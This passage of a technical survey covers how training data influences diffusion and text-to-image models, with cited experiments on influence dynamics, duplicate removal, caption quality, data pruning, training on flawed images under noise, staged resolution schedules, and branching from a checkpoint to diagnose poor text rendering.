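| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The training images that look most like a generated picture are therefore often not the ones that influenced it most. The table also shows that attribution is much harder on varied photographs with captions, where the best method scores only 0.08 higher than visual similarity.

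Liu and colleagues used the same test to check the treatment of noise. Restoring the gradients' original lengths lowered TID's score on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 percent, which supports Xie and colleagues' correction. Using different noise draws for the target and the training images lowered it by 9.2 percent. In MUCS, inconsistent noise draws lowered the score on MS-COCO by 19 percent.

Serrà and colleagues found that most methods beat random removal, but hardly any two shared more than 35 percent of their top images. Different removals can apparently disrupt the same picture, so a high AUC doesn't mean a method has found the only images that matter. Because the test removes the selections for all 20 pictures together, it can't isolate the effect of any one training image or show when during training that image mattered.

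### Influence that changes during training

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, directly measured how a training example's influence changes during training. They trained a small two-layer network to list the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, the dog example hindered learning about sparrows, because the network had to tell mammals from birds.

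Retraining without the dog example confirmed this reversal. Lee and colleagues also removed examples only during short windows of training, and the effect was greatest when the window matched the predicted peak in influence. They warn that when an example's influence changes sign, the positive and negative values can cancel out in a TracIn-style total, as with the cat in the table above.

At a larger scale, the evidence comes from language models. In the Pythia models, Lee and colleagues found that opening and closing brackets at first helped the model learn about each other, but the relationship soon reversed. Wang and colleagues estimated what would happen if an example were missing from a single update while all later updates used the same data. Its effect on the final weights is approximately

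η · (I − η_last H_last) · … · (I − η_next H_next) · g

where I is the identity matrix and each factor represents one later update. If ηH is 0.001 along some direction, 37 percent of the effect remains after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000. Later examples teach the same thing again, so the early one stops mattering. Early examples can still have lasting effects along directions where the loss is flat. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, average influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long time and then gradually higher towards the end.

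Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found nearly the opposite pattern, with the largest contributions around update 40,000 of 143,000. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues estimated the effect on the final loss, while Nishida and colleagues measured how far an example moves the weights towards their final values. An update can move the weights a long way towards those values even if later updates could have replaced it.

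Across 18 Pythia training runs, Nishida and colleagues also found that literary texts were more closely aligned with the path to the final weights early in training, and scientific and technical texts were later. The early result is less certain because, on the smallest model, their checkpoint-based estimates correlated at only 0.62 with the exact values between updates 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 0.95 after update 100,000.

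There is no comparable evidence for diffusion models. The painting that became influential at checkpoint 80 is an example of noise-level bias, and the changes that Zhang and colleagues track occur across noise levels in a finished model. The window test would be a good way to fill this gap. Researchers could train several models on the coloured shapes, leave out the red circles during a different window of a few thousand updates in each run, and measure how well each model draws red triangles. If the model learns colour late, as in Okawa and colleagues' experiments, leaving out red circles early should do little harm. Every run would have to use the same noise draws for the other images, or the effects of different noise could be mistaken for effects of timing.

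## Using training observations to choose and order data

Developers can use what they observe during training to decide how many images to include, which ones, how to caption them, and when and at which noise levels the model trains on them. Controlled experiments support some of these changes, but others are habits that large projects report without testing.

### Repetition and duplicates

During a run, the loss gap between training and held-out images warns of copying. Before the run, a developer can only estimate the risk, and a natural starting point is the number of exposures per image:

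E = τ · B / N

where B is the batch size. A second measure is τ/N, the number of updates per training image. In Bonnaire and colleagues' face experiments, copying began when this ratio reached about 300.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues ran more than 300 controlled experiments to design an open text-to-image model with 3 billion weights (*i1*, 2026). The software company Photoroom documented similar tests on its open model PRX in *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (2026). The table compares their runs with the points at which copying began in two small experiments.

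| Run | Training images | Exposures per image | Updates per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1, baseline | 168 million | 1.5 | 0.003 |
| PRX, baseline | 1 million | 26 | 0.1 |
| PRX, final fine-tuning | 3,350 | About 1,500, if the batch size was still 256 | 6 |
| Start of copying, faces | 1,024 | 154,000 | 300 |
| Start of copying, parity with G = 3 | 4,096 | 29,000 | 112 |

The baselines look safe by either measure, while the final fine-tuning comes much closer to the unsafe range because it uses so few images. But the two small experiments gave different results, and a large model differs from both in its network and data. A developer would do better to measure the constant for the intended network on small subsets and extrapolate, as Favero and colleagues did.

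Even a well-measured constant describes only the average image. In the i1 baseline, an image that occurred 1,000 times in the dataset would get about 1,500 exposures, compared with 1.5 for an image that occurred once. Removing duplicates is therefore the most obvious precaution for a large dataset.

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, describe how they did this while reducing 2.9 billion image–text pairs to a dataset of 103.8 million:

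1. They deleted images with identical web addresses.
2. They shrank each remaining image to 32 by 32 grey pixels, kept its 64 broadest wave patterns and recorded whether each was above or below the median. Images whose 64-bit codes nearly matched counted as duplicates.
3. They computed SSCD vectors, the features that Marion and Wu used to detect copies, and compared each image with its 64 nearest neighbours. They grouped images with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 and kept one from each group.

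The first two steps removed about 21.6 million images, and the third removed another 5.2 million. The third step is necessary because flipping or cropping a picture changes its 64-bit code. The code also fails to distinguish unrelated images with the same layout, such as a bee and a coffee mug on plain backgrounds.

The threshold in step 3 is a compromise. Marion and Wu counted a generated image as a copy at a similarity of 0.6, so two training images with a similarity of 0.7 would both stay in MONET even though one would count as a copy of the other under that test. A lower threshold would discard different photographs of the same scene, which probably help prevent copying because each has near neighbours in the training data.

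SSCD similarity also depends little on the text in an image. Two bar charts with the same template but entirely different data had a similarity of 0.92, so the procedure would discard one of them. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that such images would help a model learn to render text and suggest comparing the words in text-heavy images first.

To test the whole pipeline, Aubin and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-weight model, one on MONET and the other on 103.8 million random images from the original pool. The MONET model did better on prompt following, image–text similarity and aesthetic score. The higher aesthetic score was partly expected, because the pipeline had removed low-scoring images from its two largest sources. The comparison also changes filtering, captions and duplicates together, and it doesn't measure copying. The case for removing duplicates therefore still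 rests mostly on how copying works and on earlier studies of deployed models.

### Captions that state more of the image

If a model draws purple triangles when the prompt asks for blue ones, ambiguous captions are a likely cause. Captions that name more of each image's properties should fix this. To see why, suppose half the apples in a dataset are red (+1) and half are green (−1), and heavy noise hides the colour. With the caption "an apple", the best estimate of the colour is 0, and the mean squared error is 1. With "a green apple" or "a red apple", the error falls to 0. This reduction in error trains the network to use the colour word.

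The images must vary too. If every apple were green, even captions that named the colour would not teach the model to separate "green" from "apple". The training data would also need red apples or other green objects.

Photoroom tested the effect of caption length by training a PRX model with 1.2 billion weights twice, changing only the captions. Each run lasted 100,000 updates on a million synthetic images. One used detailed captions covering composition, materials and lighting, and the other used single lines such as "A rabbit sitting on top of a wooden table." FID was 18.20 with long captions and 36.84 with short ones. Two other distances, computed from different image features, also more than doubled with short captions. Photoroom attributes the difference to the ambiguity of short captions, which leave the model to average over many possible pictures. The experiment is strong evidence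 for using long captions, but FID doesn't measure whether the model had separated particular concepts.

Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions produced stronger models, but these models did worse on short prompts. Having a language model expand the prompt before generation reduced the problem. Photoroom instead suggests ending training with a mixture of long and short captions.

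In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) compared caption designs and found that dense captions made images follow prompts better but often made them less attractive and less varied. Captions of random length improved both prompt following and aesthetics without reducing variety. The choice of captions also strongly affected social biases in the generated images, so recaptioning to improve one ability can change other things too.

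The model that writes the captions matters as well. Aubin and colleagues captioned ImageNet with four vision-language models and trained an image generator on each set, plus a fifth on an equal mixture. They tested all five on prompts from all four captioners:

| Source of training captions | FID after 400,000 updates |
|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 7.5 |
| CogVLM2 | 7.3 |
| Florence-2 | 7.3 |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes long captions | 5.2 |
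| Mixture of all four | 8.0 |

Aubin and colleagues chose mixed captions for MONET because the mixture scored better on their measure of image–text agreement, even though it had the worst FID. ShareGPT4V's captions sped up training but did worse on unfamiliar prompts when used alone. The better choice depends on whether the developer cares more about realistic images or about following many styles of prompt.

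More detail in a caption helps only if it is correct. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) distinguishes a caption's precision, the share of its statements that are correct, from its recall, the share of the image's content that it mentions. If a picture shows ten things and a caption names four, one of them wrongly, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.3. With human-written captions, both improved how well images matched their prompts, but precision mattered more, probably because an error trains the network to draw the wrong thing, while an omission only leaves it uncertain.

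Even the long MONET captions don't systematically list counts, colours and spatial relations. Jeong and colleagues found that models had trouble recombining these properties, so adding them to the captions would be a useful test.

### Why hard examples are not always worth keeping

Pruning means training on a subset of the data. For classifiers, researchers often keep the examples that a partly trained network finds hard, since easy examples far from the boundary between two classes hardly affect where it lies. A generator has to learn how common each kind of image is, so easy examples matter too. Suppose 900 photographs show dogs from the front and 100 show them from the side, and the side views are harder. A classifier trained on only the hardest 100 might still tell dogs from cats, but a generator trained on them would draw only side views.

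An image's denoising loss can also be high when the model has nothing left to learn from it. Gravel has more unpredictable detail than a clear sky, so its loss stays higher even for a perfect denoiser. Choosing the images with the highest loss would therefore favour gravel throughout training.

Two studies from 2024 tested data pruning for diffusion models. The first, *Data Pruning in Generative Diffusion Models* (Briq, Wang and Kesselheim), adapted several difficulty scores from classification and compared them with random selection and clustering. The clustering method converted images into features with a pretrained network, grouped similar images and kept those nearest each group's centre.

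On 28,000 face photographs, keeping the images with the highest loss gave much worse results than keeping those with the lowest, and random selection did about as well as any other method. On ImageNet, clustering worked best. With 90 percent of the images removed, clustering improved FID by about 5 points over the full dataset, while keeping the images furthest from the cluster centres made FID much worse.

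The training budget was fixed at 120,000 updates, or about 26 exposures per image with the full dataset. A narrower set of typical images is easier to learn in that time, so the result doesn't mean that 90 percent of ImageNet is useless. Diversity also fell noticeably once clustering removed more than 75 percent of the images. When Briq and colleagues removed 99 percent, the model saw each remaining image about 2,600 times, and they found copies of training images among the samples they inspected.

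The other study, *Pruning then Reweighting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), selected images by their position among the features of their class, then gave some classes more weight. To set the weights, it compared a new model's loss on each class with that of a reference model trained on all the data, and gave more weight to classes where the new model did worse. Subtracting the reference loss removes much of the effect of unpredictable detail, such as gravel, because that detail raises both models' losses.

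These are their FIDs on CIFAR-10:

| Selection method | 10% of images | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.12 | 5.64 | 4.45 |
| Densest region of Inception features | 22.03 | 15.65 | 9.34 |
| Near the class median, ResNet-18 features | 7.39 | 5.26 | 4.31 |
| Same, with class weights | 6.71 | 4.95 | 4.18 |

The best method beat random selection by 1.41 points with 10 percent of the data but by only 0.27 points with 40 percent. A poor method did far worse than random selection.

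On ImageNet, the densest-region method, which had failed on CIFAR-10, was the best. With class weights and 20 percent of the images, it reached an FID of 13.94, compared with 17.11 for the full dataset. A second distance, based on CLIP features, was slightly better for the full dataset (0.86 against 0.91), so whether a fifth of the data was better depends on the measure.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every pruned dataset gave a better FID than the full one, even with random selection: 20.33 with 20 percent of the images, 23.44 with 60 percent and 25.91 with all of them. They take this as a sign that the data is redundant. But they fixed the number of passes through the data, so models trained on smaller sets received fewer updates. The original model may have got worse the longer they fine-tuned it. Repeating the comparison with equal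 numbers of updates would test this explanation.

More recently, Zeng and colleagues combined 12 image datasets and found that drawing equally from each was a strong default, regardless of their sizes. In a run as long as their baseline, each image in a dataset of 1.5 million would then be used about 14 times on average, and each image in a dataset of 100 million about 0.2 times. They report that repetition only slightly reduced performance when the mix was diverse. Even if quality holds up, developers should still check whether the model copies images from the smallest datasets, which are repeated most.

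Replacing real training images with synthetic ones can help up to a point. Aubin and colleagues replaced increasing shares of ImageNet with images from another generator and tested each model against real photographs. FID improved from 8.1 with no synthetic images to 7.2 with 75 percent, then worsened to 15.0 with 100 percent. Diversity stayed at 0.59 or 0.60 as long as the training data included some real images, and fell to 0.47 when it had none.

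### Using flawed images only where the noise hides the flaw

A blurred photograph may still have a good layout, which is lost if developers discard the photograph. Since every training update has a noise level, they can instead keep the photograph and use it only in updates with enough noise to hide the blur.

The linear case from earlier shows why this is possible. Suppose a fine pattern has variance 0.01 in sharp images and 0.0001 in blurred ones. At σ = 0.1, the noisy variances are 0.02 and 0.0101, which are easy to tell apart. At σ = 1, they are 1.01 and 1.0001, which differ by only about 1 percent. Broad patterns are still visible at that noise level, and blur hardly changes them, so the network can learn about layout from blurred images.

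Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, turned this into a training method:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish noisy sharp images from noisy flawed ones at every noise level.
2. For each flawed image, find the lowest noise level at which the classifier is almost reduced to guessing. Call this σ_min.
3. Add that much noise to the image once and keep only the noisy version, x_min.
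4. Use x_min only for updates with σ above σ_min, adding more noise to reach σ.

The ordinary loss needs a clean target, and here the only clean version is flawed. Daras and colleagues therefore compare x_min with a blend of the denoiser's output and its input:

α · D(x, σ) + (1 − α) · x, with α = 1 − σ_min²/σ²

This blend is the best estimate of the less noisy image x_min if D(x, σ) is the best estimate of the clean one, because x_min already contains a fraction σ_min²/σ² of the noise variance. For σ_min = 2 and σ = 4, the blend is three quarters denoiser output and one quarter noisy input. The network thus learns to predict a clean image without ever receiving the blurred image as its target.

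In a controlled test on CIFAR-10, Daras and colleagues blurred 90 percent of the images and measured FID against the original dataset:

| Blur width | Sharp images only | All images at every noise level | Blurred images above σ_min only | Average σ_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.79 | 28.26 | 6.00 | 1.93 |
| 1.0 | 8.79 | 45.32 | 6.16 | 2.84 |

Training on the blurred images at every noise level gave very poor results, but using them only under heavy noise was better than discarding them. The method suits defects in fine detail. A colour cast or fog changes broad patterns and remains detectable under much heavier noise, so the image can be used for fewer updates.

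For a text-to-image model, they applied the method to DiffusionDB, a collection of 10.7 million pictures from an outdated image generator. Using these pictures only at noise levels σ above 2 improved FID on COCO photographs from 12.37 to 10.61 and raised the score on GenEval, a test of prompt following, from 0.44 to 0.47. They did not tune this threshold. On ImageNet, where they had to estimate which images were flawed, the gains were much smaller.

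Images of the wrong subject can also help at low noise levels, where a denoiser needs only a small patch around each pixel, as long as their patches look right. When training used only 10 percent of a set of dog photographs, adding cat images at low noise levels improved the FID for dogs from 12.08 to 8.92. The choice of cutoff matters, since using all the cat images up to σ = 0.2 improved it only to 11.14.

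Medium noise levels then have the fewest usable images, because neither trick applies. Dodson and colleagues found that networks also learn to copy at these levels. Daras and colleagues report less memorization on ImageNet and credit the noise added in step 3. Still, a developer with very few good images should measure the loss gap at medium noise separately, since the model may repeat those few images many times there.

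### What to train on first

Large text-to-image models usually train in stages. They begin with many small images, move to larger ones, and often finish on a small collection of especially good pictures. A major reason to begin with small images is that they take less computation. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a square image 512 pixels wide has 256 patches, and one 1,024 pixels wide has 1,024. Attention compares every patch with every other, so that part of the computation grows sixteenfold.

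The same noise level also hides less of the layout in a larger image. Shrinking an image to half its width averages each block of four pixels, which halves the standard deviation of independent noise. A large image at σ = 1 therefore hides its layout about as much as the half-size version at σ = 0.5. Using the same mix of noise levels in the high-resolution stage would train the network less on layout.

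Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026) gives the full schedule for a training run that took one day on 32 graphics processors and cost about $1,500. The model trained for 100,000 updates on batches of 1,024 images at 512 pixels, then for 20,000 updates on batches of 512 images at 1,024 pixels, so more than 90 percent of image exposures were at the lower resolution. Photoroom skipped the usual first stage at 256 pixels and turned off REPA, the alignment with a pretrained vision model, for the second stage.

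According to Photoroom, the second stage mostly sharpened details without changing the composition. This fits the idea that a model can learn layout before detail, but the post doesn't compare this schedule with another using the same amount of compute. It attributes the remaining texture glitches and odd anatomy to too little training and data variety, but doesn't test either explanation.

Zeng and colleagues found that the data for the high-resolution stage didn't need to cover as many subjects as the low-resolution data. The model can apparently keep its knowledge of subjects while learning to draw them in more detail. This is useful because large, sharp images are scarcer.

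Photoroom proposes another order, starting with synthetic images and adding real ones later, based on a comparison of the two sources. It trained one model on about a million synthetic images and another on about a million real photographs, then compared both models' outputs with a separate set of real photographs. The model trained on real photographs had a better FID (16.6 against 18.2), but the one trained on synthetic images did better on the other two distance measures. In the samples, synthetic data gave cleaner layouts and real data gave more natural texture. Because each model was trained on only one source, the experiment did not test the proposed order.

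For the last stage, Photoroom fine-tuned a model for 20,000 updates on Alchemist, a set of 3,350 carefully chosen pictures with captions. It shows pairs of images from before and after fine-tuning and reports better composition and polish with no clear harm to generalization. Daras and colleagues found that fine-tuning another model on the best subset gave a slightly better FID than their own method (10.27 against 10.61) but a lower diversity score (3.22 against 3.65).

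Curated data can also come first. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained on a selected 10 percent of the images for the first 87.5 percent of training, then on all the images. FID improved from 6.71 to 4.58. The comparison run never used the additional images, so the improvement could come from including them at all rather than from adding them late.

The evidence for these practices is therefore uneven:

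| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Long captions | Controlled comparisons in two projects |
| Equal numbers of images from each dataset | Controlled comparisons in one project |
| Narrower data at high resolution | Controlled comparisons in one project |
| Flawed images only under heavy noise | Controlled comparisons on several datasets |
| Duplicate removal | Tested only together with other filters |
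| Starting at 512 pixels instead of 256 | Reported without a comparison |
| Synthetic images first, real ones later | Proposed after comparing the sources separately |
| Final tuning on a few thousand images | Selected examples, plus a measured loss of diversity in another model |

To test the effect of order, two runs would need the same images, captions, number of exposures and learning rate at each update, with only the sequence changed. If the learning rates differed, the images that come last could seem more useful only because the weights were changing in smaller steps.

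### Finding out why text lags behind

Suppose a model generates convincing street scenes after 500,000 updates, but the shop signs are still gibberish. The developer plots the legibility of the text against training time and finds that it is rising slowly. From this curve alone, the developer can't tell whether the model needs more training or more pictures of signs.

A toy formula shows the difficulty. Let s be the share of training images that contain writing, w the weight of the relevant noise levels in the loss, and q the highest accuracy that the captions allow. A factor r covers everything else, including the network's design. If learning follows a simple exponential, then

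accuracy = q · (1 − exp(−r · s · w · τ))

Early in training, this is approximately q · r · s · w · τ, so the slope gives only the product of the four factors q, r, s and w. A model trained on twice as many text images with captions half as good would start with the same curve. Even after the curve levels off and gives q, only the product of r, s and w is known.

The solution is to change one factor at a time from the same starting point. The developer saves the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the moving average at update 500,000, then starts several branches from there. Each branch gets the same amount of computation, say the equivalent of 50,000 ordinary updates. Giving each branch the same number of updates would be unfair because updates with longer captions take more computation.

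One branch continues unchanged, to measure the benefit of longer training and serve as the control for the rest. A second replaces some of the images with ones that contain writing, keeping the total the same. A third keeps the original images but uses captions that quote the visible words exactly. A fourth changes only the loss weights, for example by doubling the weight on low noise levels, where letter strokes take shape. A fifth branch that combines the added images with the exact captions is worth including, since extra pictures of signs may teach little if the captions omit the words on them.

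All the branches then generate images from the same prompts and starting noise, and a text-recognition program measures how many requested characters are right. Here is an invented set of results, starting from a score of 0.20:

| Branch | Text score | Gain over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training only | 0.24 | – |
| More text images | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Better captions | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| More text images and better captions | 0.41 | 0.17 |
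| Changed loss weights | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Training longer accounts for 0.04 of every branch's gain, so comparing each branch with the starting score would overstate the effect of the changes. The two data changes together produce a gain of 0.17, compared with the 0.08 their separate gains would suggest, so the model seems to lack text images with informative captions. Changing the loss weights made little difference, and may not have helped at all if repeated control runs with different random draws vary by 0.02.

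The developer should also test the model's other abilities and check whether it copies training images. If 10 percent of 25 million draws came from 10,000 text images, each would get about 250 exposures. Charts and posters that duplicate removal discarded by mistake are an inexpensive source of more images. Better captions can require a lot of computation, since recaptioning took about 79 percent of the 175,000 processor-hours needed to build MONET. It makes sense to recaption a small sample for the test before recaptioning the rest.

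If no branch helps, the cause may be something other than the data or the loss. Many models generate a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Compressing and decoding real photographs of signs takes minutes and shows whether text survives this process. If the letters come out illegible, training the denoiser further won't fix them.

The network's design can matter as much as the data. Zeng and colleagues trained three versions of their baseline on the same data, differing mainly in how the network combines text with the image. The versions scored similarly on general prompt following (84.7, 85.9 and 86.8 out of 100) but differed widely on rendering long text (0.211, 0.293 and 0.439). Adding a second text encoder to the weakest version raised its long-text score to 0.303. A developer who saw only that version's learning curve could easily have blamed the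 data. Such changes are hard to test by branching from a checkpoint, because the saved weights belong to one design, so comparing designs requires training small models from the beginning.
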